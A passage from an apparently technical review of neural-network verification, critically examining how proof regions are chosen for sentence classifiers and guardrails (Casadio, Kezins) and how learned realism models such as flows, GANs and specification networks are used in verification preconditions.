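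The convex hull of the seven points, which contains only their weighted averages, is a tighter shape than a box. Casadio and colleagues rejected it because it takes too much computation. It would also have generalised badly. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a 30-dimensional space, and a new paraphrase would almost certainly fall outside it.

To measure generalisability, they generated 144,500 edited robot questions and 11,209 edited medical queries, with typing errors as well as word edits. The proofs in this table come from ERAN, a verifier that can fail to prove a true property:

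| Regions | Robot: average volume | Robot: proved | Robot: edits inside | Medical: average volume | Medical: proved | Medical: edits inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, shrunk | 7.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0% | 50.9% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0% | 37.1% |
| 50 clusters | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0% | – | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0% | – |
| 100 clusters | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.3% | – | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0% | – |
| 200 clusters | 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.5% | – | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.1% | – |
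| 250 clusters | 6.4 × 10⁻²² | 0.4% | – | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.1% | – |
| Boxes around edited sentences | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.8% | 47.7% | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸ | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| Cubes, epsilon 0.05 | 1.0 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0% | 38.5% | 1.0 × 10⁻³⁰ | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Cubes, epsilon 0.005 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.7% | 1.95% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 97.9% | 0.09% |

On the medical data, the smallest cubes contain only 10 of the 11,209 edited queries, even though their share of successful proofs is excellent. Casadio and colleagues call such results mathematically sound but practically useless, and want researchers to report generalisability routinely.

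Boxes around edited sentences are easier to verify than cubes of similar size. Marabou, which is slower but more precise than ERAN, verifies 11.7% of the boxes for the robot questions, compared with 1.8% of the cubes with an epsilon of 0.05. On the medical data, it verifies 61.6% of the boxes and 38.0% of the cubes. So a region's shape, as well as its volume, affects whether it can be verified.

The gain in generalisability is less convincing. On the medical data it is 28 more queries out of 11,209, although the boxes have 200 times the volume of the cubes. On the robot questions it is 9 percentage points, but the eleven kinds of word edit in the target set include the six used to draw the boxes. Changing the tense of a sentence with only one verb gives the same result every time, so that edit probably lies in the box because the box was drawn around it.

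The paper gives 3,400 as the number of robot cubes, but it was probably 2,890. The reported total volume of the small cubes, 2.89 × 10⁻⁵⁷, is 2,890 times the volume of one cube, and 144,500 is 50 edits for each of 2,890 sentences. Those 2,890 sentences are 85% of the positive sentences, presumably the training set.

### Sentences in boxes without a proof

The two percentages can't be compared directly, because generalisability counts every region, including those the verifier could not prove. The single large box contains 50.9% of the edited robot questions, but the verifier proved nothing about it. In the toy example with an epsilon of 0.05, all four paraphrases lie in a square, but only two lie in a verified square.

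A user of the chatbot would care about the share of sentences that fall in proved regions, but Casadio and colleagues don't report it. We can estimate it roughly by multiplying the share of boxes proved by the share of sentences that fall in any box, assuming that proved boxes contain as many edits as the others. They trained their best networks adversarially, by searching each box for the point that the network gets most wrong and training on that point. For these networks, Marabou proved 45.1% of the boxes around edited robot questions, which gives 0.451 × 0.477, or about 22%. For the medical queries, the estimate is 0.822 × 0.287, or about 24%. The true shares are probably lower, because larger boxes tend to hold more sentences and are harder to prove.

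Adversarial training also brings back the problem of the trivial network. All the regions belong to the positive class, so a classifier that answers "robot question" to everything would have a verifiability of 100%, with generalisability unchanged. On the test questions, it would have 50% precision and 100% recall. Some of the trained networks moved towards this behaviour. With Sentence-BERT, training on the boxes raised recall on the test questions from 91.3% to 98.6% and lowered precision from 95.7% to 85.0%. With a larger encoder of 2.7 billion parameters, recall reached 99.8% and precision fell to 60.2%.

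Casadio and colleagues accept some false alarms, since a chatbot that needlessly says it is a machine does little harm. That is reasonable for a safety filter, but precision then has to be reported with the other two percentages. Checking regions around a few typical negative sentences, such as greetings, would also catch the network that classifies every input as positive.

### The wrong sentence in the box

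A region can also contain real sentences that belong to the other class. Casadio and colleagues start from "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and ask Vicuna to rephrase it. One of the answers, "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human.

If a verified region contains both sentences, the network provably misclassifies the second one as a question about its identity. A better network that told the two sentences apart would fail the property, much as a better braking network failed the property about the overtaking van.

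Such a case can arise because the encoder places sentences with different meanings close together, or because the paraphrasing software changes a sentence's meaning and the box is then built to include the bad paraphrase. A better encoder would not help in the second case.

Casadio and colleagues propose a measure called embedding error, which is the share of regions that contain at least one known sentence of the wrong class. A region with one such sentence counts the same as a region with fifty. The measure depends on which wrong-class sentences the researchers have collected, so an embedding error of 0% may only mean that they didn't collect the ones that fall inside the regions.

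How serious such an error is depends on what the filter is for. A harmless sentence in a region meant to contain only dangerous requests is needlessly refused, while a dangerous sentence in a region meant to contain only safe requests gets through certified as safe.

### How good the paraphrases are

Two people checked 290 pairs of original and edited sentences, judging among other things whether the edited sentence still belonged to the same class. They found that simple typing and word edits mostly preserved the class. For the robot questions, they judged the class wrong in 0.9% of the typing edits and 4.5% of the word edits, and were unsure about roughly another 10%.

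Vicuna's rephrasings did much worse. One annotator found that 20% of the rephrased robot questions had changed class, and the other found 24%. These figures come from only 50 sentences, but if each rephrasing independently has a 20% chance of changing class, a box around five of them has only a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of containing none that changed.

The annotators often disagreed about which sentences had changed, and their agreement on the class was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. In one pair they did agree on, the original asks whether a computer having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", and the edited version asks whether this would make "it" a machine or a person. Both annotators rated the two as very similar in meaning, but without "you" the question is no longer about the chatbot.

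With medical queries, Vicuna tended to miss the meaning or add to it. It turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" and asked for help finding a period that someone had "misplaced". It also added low blood sugar as the cause in a question about headaches after skipping meals, though the patient had not mentioned it.

Nobody can check 144,500 sentences by hand, so Casadio and colleagues also tried two automatic measures. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings v and w:

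cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

They discarded every edit whose similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. With Sentence-BERT, this filter kept 67% of Vicuna's versions of the robot questions and 99% of the word edits. With another encoder, it kept 82% of the same Vicuna sentences. The filter is partly circular, because it relies on the same kind of encoder whose placement of sentences is in doubt. It can also reject good paraphrases. It dropped 12% of the robot questions with a single typing error, presumably because the encoder handled the misspelt word badly.

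The other measure, ROUGE-N, counts how many words or sequences of N words two sentences share. It can reveal added material, but a good paraphrase may share few words with the original. Some published scores also look miscalculated. Before filtering, Vicuna's sentences are reported to share 50% of their single words with the originals and 56% of their two-word sequences. The second figure should normally be no higher than the first, because when two sentences share a sequence, they nearly always share its words too.

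Generalisability is a limited measure because its target set consists of machine-made variations on the training sentences. If the set contains bad paraphrases, a region gets a higher score for including sentences of the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues say they did not negate medical queries, because "no pain" and "pain" are different complaints, but their list of edits for the medical target set includes negation.

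Five of the eleven kinds of edit for the robot questions are typing errors. A region can contain many questions with typing errors and still miss an ordinary new wording, such as "Is there a real person on the other end?" The test questions in the two datasets were written or collected independently of the edits, so a simple and stricter test would be to count how many of them fall in the verified regions.

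### Follow-up work on guardrails and finite lists

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, carried the rotated boxes over to guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts to a chatbot for harmful content. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew the boxes around the representations of toxic prompts in the last hidden layer. From there, only a weighted sum and a sigmoid, a function that squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1, remain to be computed. No verifier is necessary, because the lowest sum in a box with bounds l and u is

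z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where w stands for the weights and b for a constant. With weights 2 and −1, b = 0 and a box from 0.3 to 0.5 and from 0.1 to 0.4, the lowest sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The sigmoid turns this into a score of 0.55, so the whole box passes at a threshold of 0.5.

They tested the boxes on 100 toxic prompts held back from the 10,000 in their dataset, ToxiGen. This is a harder test than using edits of known sentences, although ToxiGen is machine-generated. For GPT-2, a single box contained 83% of the held-back prompts, but also roughly half of the 100 harmless ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, it contained only 23%, and splitting the prompts into clusters raised this to 28% at most. Llama was the most accurate of the three classifiers, so an accurate network can still be hard to describe with boxes.

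For every classifier, the single box and at least one of the clustered boxes contained a point that the classifier would let through. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have safety holes. They can't turn these counterexamples back into text, so they looked at the prompts used to build the boxes and found that several scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. The classifiers therefore do miss some toxic prompts. But any box around a missed prompt must fail, and running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts would have revealed the same mistakes without a box. Building the boxes only from prompts that the classifier gets right would show whether there are further holes between those prompts, though nobody could tell whether any real prompt falls in one.

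Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the toxic prompts, and calculated the share of each distribution that the classifier flags. At the threshold that best balances misses and false alarms, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages hold for real prompts only as far as the fitted distributions resemble them.

Another way to deal with the embedding gap is to give up continuous regions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) has the author list two finite sets of edits for each text, those that keep the meaning, such as synonyms, and those that change it, such as a negation or a different quantity. The certificate's gap is the smallest squared distance that a meaning-changing edit moves the embedding, minus the largest squared distance that a harmless edit moves it. If these distances are 0.25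 and 0.04, the gap is 0.21. An encoder that gave every text the same embedding would be perfectly stable under harmless edits, but its gap would be 0.

Every point in such a check is the embedding of an actual text, so there is no embedding gap. However, the certificate covers only the edits in the two lists, and someone still has to put each edit in the right list.

Other researchers keep continuous regions but look for better shapes. *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (2026) fits curved surfaces to the embeddings of related sentences, generates new points on those surfaces, and compares them with points from straight-line interpolation and random noise. If paraphrases lie on thin curved sheets, even the best-rotated box around them will be mostly empty. But a curved region is harder to use as a precondition, since many verifiers accept only linear constraints.

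Boxes are still the usual choice. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) credits Casadio and colleagues with being the first to argue for using them systematically in both training and verification. The yearly verifier contest has included a language benchmark, safenlp, since 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists both proofs and counterexamples for it. The 2026 contest, which Ladner and colleagues describe, still used the benchmark.

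## Learned models of the data as part of the property

Nobody can write down which vectors stand for real sentences, or which settings of 784 pixels look like a handwritten digit. A neural network can learn an approximation from examples, and some researchers put such a network into the precondition:

for all x, P(x) and x is realistic ⇒ Q(f(x))

The learned model can work as a filter, so that the verifier ignores every input the model rejects, or as a generator, so that it considers only inputs the model can produce. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) designed a model that does both.

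### A region with a chosen probability

A generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an input such as a picture. VeriFlow uses a flow model, a generator F that also runs backwards, so every picture x has exactly one code z = F⁻¹(x). In the basic version, the codes follow a Laplace distribution, so a code becomes less likely as |z₁| + … + |zₙ| grows. The most likely codes therefore fill a diamond around zero, and a standard formula gives the radius r(q) of the diamond that holds a share q of all codes.

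The likelihood of a picture follows from that of its code:

p(x) = p_code(F⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of F⁻¹, and its determinant measures how much the flow stretches or squeezes space around x. If this factor is the same everywhere, the likeliest codes produce the likeliest pictures. The most typical share q of all pictures is then

F({z : |z₁| + … + |zₙ| ≤ r(q)})

VeriFlow keeps the factor constant through its choice of layers. The main layer splits its input into two groups, copies the first and shifts the second by an amount that depends on the first: y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁). Subtracting m(x₁) undoes the step, and the shift preserves volume. If m is a ReLU network, the whole flow is piecewise linear, which verifiers can handle. Abu Zaid and colleagues feed the flow's output into the classifier and verify the two as one network, with the code as its input.

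The braking network, b = ReLU(v − d), shows how this works. Suppose recordings show cars at about 20 m/s with about 50 metres to the vehicle ahead, and more at higher speeds. A tiny flow for this data could be:

v = 0.4 + 0.05 z₁
d = v + 0.1 + 0.05 z₂

When each code consists of two Laplace-distributed numbers, the share of codes within radius r is 1 − (1 + r)e⁻ʳ. A radius of 1.68 covers the most typical half of all driving, and a radius of 3.89 covers the most typical 90%.

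The engineer now wants to prove that the car does not brake in ordinary traffic, written b = 0. The network brakes only if v − d = −0.1 − 0.05 z₂ is positive, which requires z₂ < −2. The property therefore holds on the most typical half of inputs. On the most typical 90%, the verifier can return the counterexample z₁ = 0, z₂ = −3, which is a car travelling at 20 m/s only 35 metres behind another. The engineer had to choose only q, not bounds on distance or speed.

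### Digits with and without the flow

Abu Zaid and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 10 by 10 pixels, trained a flow for each digit, and trained classifiers with about 90% accuracy. Their property requires the classifier's confidence to exceed a threshold whenever it picks a certain digit. They define confidence as the score of that digit minus a tenth of the sum of the other nine scores.

The classifier failed for both digits tested, 7 and 8. The counterexamples were noise when any greyscale image was allowed, but they looked like a 7 and an 8 when the precondition admitted only the most typical 1% according to the flow. A developer can learn more from a readable 7 that gets a low score than from noise. The comparison consists of a few printed images, though, and the threshold also matters. With the same region and thresholds from 1 to 15, some counterexamples looked less typical than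 others.

The support of such a precondition is q by design, so a proof for the most typical 1% of digits does not cover the other 99%. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, weight each error by how often its input occurs in use. The sum is the probability of failure on a random demand, a measure from the safety standard IEC 61508. If a property holds on the most typical share q of inputs and the flow is accurate, this probability is at most 1 − q. For q = 0.01 the bound is 99%, which is too weak to be useful.

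Raising q does not always help much. In the braking example, the largest diamond on which the car never brakes has a radius of 2 and holds 59% of driving, so the upper bound on braking is 41%. But the car brakes in only about 7% of driving, the share with z₂ below −2. The bound is loose because the proof fails if the car brakes at even one point in the diamond.

This gets worse with more inputs. With 100 Laplace numbers, one for each pixel, the diamond that holds the most typical 1% has a radius of about 78. One of its corners is the code with one number at 78 and the rest at zero. Such numbers have an average size of 1, and the chance that a given one reaches 78 is about 10⁻³⁴. The diamond therefore counts this code among the "most typical 1%", although the flow's training data almost certainly contained nothing like it.

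Abu Zaid and colleagues ran into this problem and report that solvers tend to return extreme points of the region, which often produce unreal-looking pictures. To address this, they draw the sum of absolute values from a log-normal distribution, which does not grow with the number of pixels. By the same arithmetic, the corner of the 1% diamond is then about 28 times as large as an average number instead of 78 times, but still far from ordinary codes.

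### How well the flow fits

Abu Zaid and colleagues measured fit mainly by likelihood, meaning how probable the flow makes unseen test pictures. On full-size MNIST, the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was −1,679 with normally distributed codes, −1,880 with Laplace codes and −2,013 with the log-normal version. But the log-normal version came last on each of three toy datasets with two inputs. They also judged by eye whether sampled digits looked right.

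An average likelihood doesn't show whether the edge of the region is in the right place, so Abu Zaid and colleagues compared the sums of absolute values computed from the codes of real pictures with the sums the theory predicts. Both the Laplace and the log-normal versions fitted badly at the low end, where the most typical 1% lies. A region labelled "1%" may therefore hold noticeably more or less than 1% of real digits. An engineer can measure this by running held-out digits backwards through the flow and counting how many codes land in the region. Abu Zaid and colleagues call for more systematic research on this question.

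The scaling results need similar care. The experiments timed complete proofs of a true property, that the classifier labels everything in the region as 0. For classifiers with one to fifteen layers, run time grew linearly with depth, and both ERAN and Marabou finished within seconds, although Marabou took up to 70 times as long. Larger regions were much harder for Marabou, which hit its 200-second limit on one where ERAN proved the property in 20 milliseconds.

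None of these proofs covered the whole 1% region. ERAN's method needs a shape called a zonotope, and the diamond is not one, so Abu Zaid and colleagues verified only part of it. The experiments show that attaching a small flow does not in itself make verification slow, but they do not show that a verifier can prove anything about most digits.

### Searching what a generator can draw

The idea of putting a generator in front of the classifier is older than VeriFlow. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which learn to draw pictures that another network cannot tell from real ones. They trained one generator G for each digit. A classifier C meets their definition of global robustness if, for each digit c,

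P(for all x′ within ε of x, C(G(x′)) = c) ≥ 1 − δ

where x is a random code. The statement inside the probability is a local robustness property, but the ball is around a code instead of a picture. A small step in the code can shift or bend a pen stroke, which would take a very large change in the pixels.

The guarantee is statistical and concerns only pictures from these generators. Estimating the probability to within about 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 random codes, each with its own verification run. A run took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, so Fijalkow and Gupta considered a full check infeasible with the tools of the time. They searched for violations instead and found some in less than a minute.

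They also measured plain accuracy on generated digits. All their classifiers scored above 99% on the ordinary test set, so that test barely distinguished them. On digits from a generator trained with rotated, sheared and shifted examples, the scores ranged from 92.8% to 97.7%.

The generator may cause part of that drop. Fijalkow and Gupta asked five people to rate 100 generated digits and report that 96 were correctly identified, although their breakdown adds up to 97. Most classifiers gave the intended answer for about 99% of the digits from their simpler generator, more often than the people did. If the rated digits came from that generator, the classifiers gave the intended answer for some images that people could not identify, and a high score partly reflects agreement between two networks trained on the same data.

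### Learning a shift such as shear

Instead of all realistic digits, one can model the ways in which a single picture may change. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained a generator on pairs of clean and altered pictures. It receives a clean picture x and a code z, and returns an altered version. For each picture, two further networks supply the centre μ(x) and the spread σ(x) of the codes. The region is

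S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}

A proof guarantees that the classifier gives the right class to every picture in S(x), for this one x. This is local robustness with a learned shape in place of the epsilon-ball. Wu and colleagues took 100 test pictures that the classifier got right and counted how many they could certify within 20 minutes each:

| Data and shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
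|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Small photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Small photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The other pictures include timeouts as well as counterexamples, so a count of 4 does not mean that the classifier fails on 96.

The radius δ is hard to interpret because it isn't a physical quantity such as an angle or a density of fog, and Wu and colleagues note that its meaning changes with the picture and the generator. The rows therefore don't show that a classifier tolerates blur better than shear. But δ is measured in units of the spread, so one can estimate how much of the shift it covers. If the codes follow a normal distribution, at most 8% lie within 0.1 of the centre and at most 38% within 0.5.

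A real sheared digit also need not lie exactly in S(x). Wu and colleagues rely on a theorem that, under favourable training conditions, some generated picture is probably within a small distance β of the real one. The verification proof does not cover that distance. It would be easy to measure here, because they produced the altered pictures with a program.

In another experiment they compared four training methods on sheared digits. The method that uses knowledge of the shift during training did best, with 86.6% of digits certified at δ = 0.1, against 62.4% for ordinary training. If its extra training pictures came from the same generator as the property, some of that gain comes from learning the generator rather than shear. Two of the other methods had nearly the same accuracy on generated pictures, 78.7% and 79.5%, but very different shares of certified digits, 37.0% and 73.8% respectively.

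### A specification network for stop signs

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to verify that a car slows down when a stop sign appears in front of it. Pixel bounds can't express "stop sign", so they use a second network g that recognises one:

g(x) = yes ⇒ f(x) = decelerate

The network g is called a specification network. A proof guarantees that the car decelerates on every image for which g outputs "yes", whether or not the image shows a stop sign. If g misses a snow-covered stop sign, the property doesn't require the car to decelerate on that image.

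They also filter out unrealistic images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, usually badly if the input is unfamiliar. Their precondition admits only images that the autoencoder rebuilds to within ε at every pixel. For the confidence property on digits, they report that none of the counterexamples they looked at without the filter resembled the data, while the two they print with the filter look like digits.

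The designs differ in what a successful proof covers:

| Design | What the second model does | Inputs a proof covers | Can the region be empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Zaid and colleagues | generates inputs and can also score a given one | the most typical share q, as the flow estimates it | no |
| Fijalkow and Gupta | generates inputs | everything near a random code, with a stated probability | no |
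| Wu and colleagues | generates variations of one picture | variations of that picture up to radius δ | no |
| Xie and colleagues | accepts or rejects inputs | every input the second network accepts | yes |

The last column covers only the learned part. Adding further conditions can make any of these regions empty.

Verifier support for such queries has since improved. Xie and colleagues had to modify Marabou to accept several networks, and Abu Zaid and colleagues were still asking for better support in 2024. VNN-LIB 2.0 now provides it, and the contest's cGAN and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks contain such queries.

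### What the second network gets wrong

The autoencoder for digits compresses 196 pixels into ten neurons, and ε ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. Pen strokes have sharp edges, so the filter probably rejects most real digits and accepts the smoother shapes that ten neurons can describe. Measuring the support, here the share of test digits that pass the filter, would show whether it does.

A GAN has a similar problem. Its codes usually contain far fewer numbers than the picture has pixels, so the pictures it can generate form a thin surface, and a new real digit will almost never lie exactly on it. A flow avoids this because its codes have as many numbers as the picture has pixels.

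A specification network g makes mistakes like any other classifier, and it will output "yes" for some noise. The verifier searches for any disagreement between g and the main network f, so it finds g's mistakes as readily as f's. On MNIST, Xie and colleagues tested whether f outputs a digit whenever g detects it. Every run produced a counterexample except one, which timed out. Somebody has to look at each counterexample to decide which network is wrong.

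Wu and colleagues describe the same work for their generators and consider it useful either way, because strange pictures show where the generator needs more data and natural ones show where the classifier does. They call for people to validate both the learned shifts and the counterexamples, and compare this to how verification teams in industry keep revising specifications with product teams. Robey (2024) repeats the call in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, but this is not independent support, because the chapter reprints the paper, of which he is a joint first author.

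If every training picture of a stop sign was taken in daylight, the specification network and the network being verified may both ignore signs at night, and the property will still hold. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training the specification network on different data, preferably with a different architecture and settings. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies could supply such networks.

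Fijalkow and Gupta come closest to testing how much the choice of data matters. They trained two generators on separate halves of a larger digit collection, with about 17,000 images of each digit per half. The two generators gave much the same results for every classifier tested. This suggests that the particular sample matters little, but the test can't rule out a flaw in the whole collection, since both halves would share that flaw.

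On traffic signs, Xie and colleagues proved the detection property for every network they tested. They think the low resolution of 16 by 16 pixels explains this. But the property may have been vacuous, because if a specification network always outputs "no", no input meets the property's condition. The specification networks had three hidden layers of five neurons, and most training pictures presumably showed other signs, so a network that always output "no" would have been right most of the time. Xie and colleagues don't report whether their specification networks ever output "yes". Running each one on real pictures of its sign would test this.

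Adding a sound realism model to a sound precondition can also leave no inputs that satisfy it. For example, the original braking property says that d ≤ 0.2 and v ≥ 0.4 imply b > 0, and an engineer might add the condition "and the situation is among the most typical 90%". In the toy flow, the original conditions require z₂ to be −6 or lower, but the 90% diamond reaches only to −3.89. No input meets all three conditions, so the property is vacuous. The engineer would have to raise q above 98% for the region to include any inputs that meet the original conditions.

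### Do unrealistic inputs matter?

Xie and colleagues, like Cordeiro and colleagues, see little value in counterexamples from outside the data. But the braking example shows that rare inputs are easily mistaken for irrelevant ones. A realism model learns how often inputs occur, and people tend to write safety properties for inputs that hardly ever occur.

An attacker also chooses inputs, and has no reason to choose typical ones. Wu and colleagues accept that epsilon-balls suit malicious threats, but consider learned shifts better for changes such as weather. A sticker on a stop sign may not appear in the training data, and a generator trained on snow and fog would not produce one. If strangers can send inputs to a system, a proof restricted to realistic inputs does not cover attacks that use unrealistic ones.

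Some requirements are meant to hold for every input, and a realism condition would only weaken them. One is fairness as Xie and colleagues define it, which requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex get the same output. If a loan application mentions maternity leave, changing only the recorded sex gives an unusual record. A realism condition might exclude that record, and the discrimination would go undetected.

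Abu Zaid and colleagues also use their flow to check whether a classifier's confidence stays low in the tail of the distribution, since it should be unsure about a picture unlike anything in its training set. The solver found odd-looking versions of 0 and 9 that the classifier labelled with high confidence. They describe the region inconsistently, as both a 9% tail and the most typical 1%. The idea is still useful because the required behaviour depends on the region, with correct labels required on typical inputs and low confidence on strange ones.

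The right precondition depends on the purpose of the proof. If the goal is to find faults worth fixing, or to estimate how a system will perform in normal use, the precondition should cover only realistic inputs, because examining noise images takes time and reveals little. A proof meant to cover attackers, sensor faults and rare emergencies should include every input that could physically reach the network, even though this produces false alarms.

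A system can also enforce the condition instead of assuming it. With a flow, the program can compute the code of each incoming input, check whether it lies in the verified diamond, and send everything else to a fallback. The proof then holds for every input that passes the check, including any that an attacker designed to pass it. The weak point becomes the fallback, which has to handle the rejected inputs. In the toy flow, a gate at 90% would reject every emergency and many harmless situations, so the fallback would need a way to tell them apart, and somebody would have to write a property for that too.
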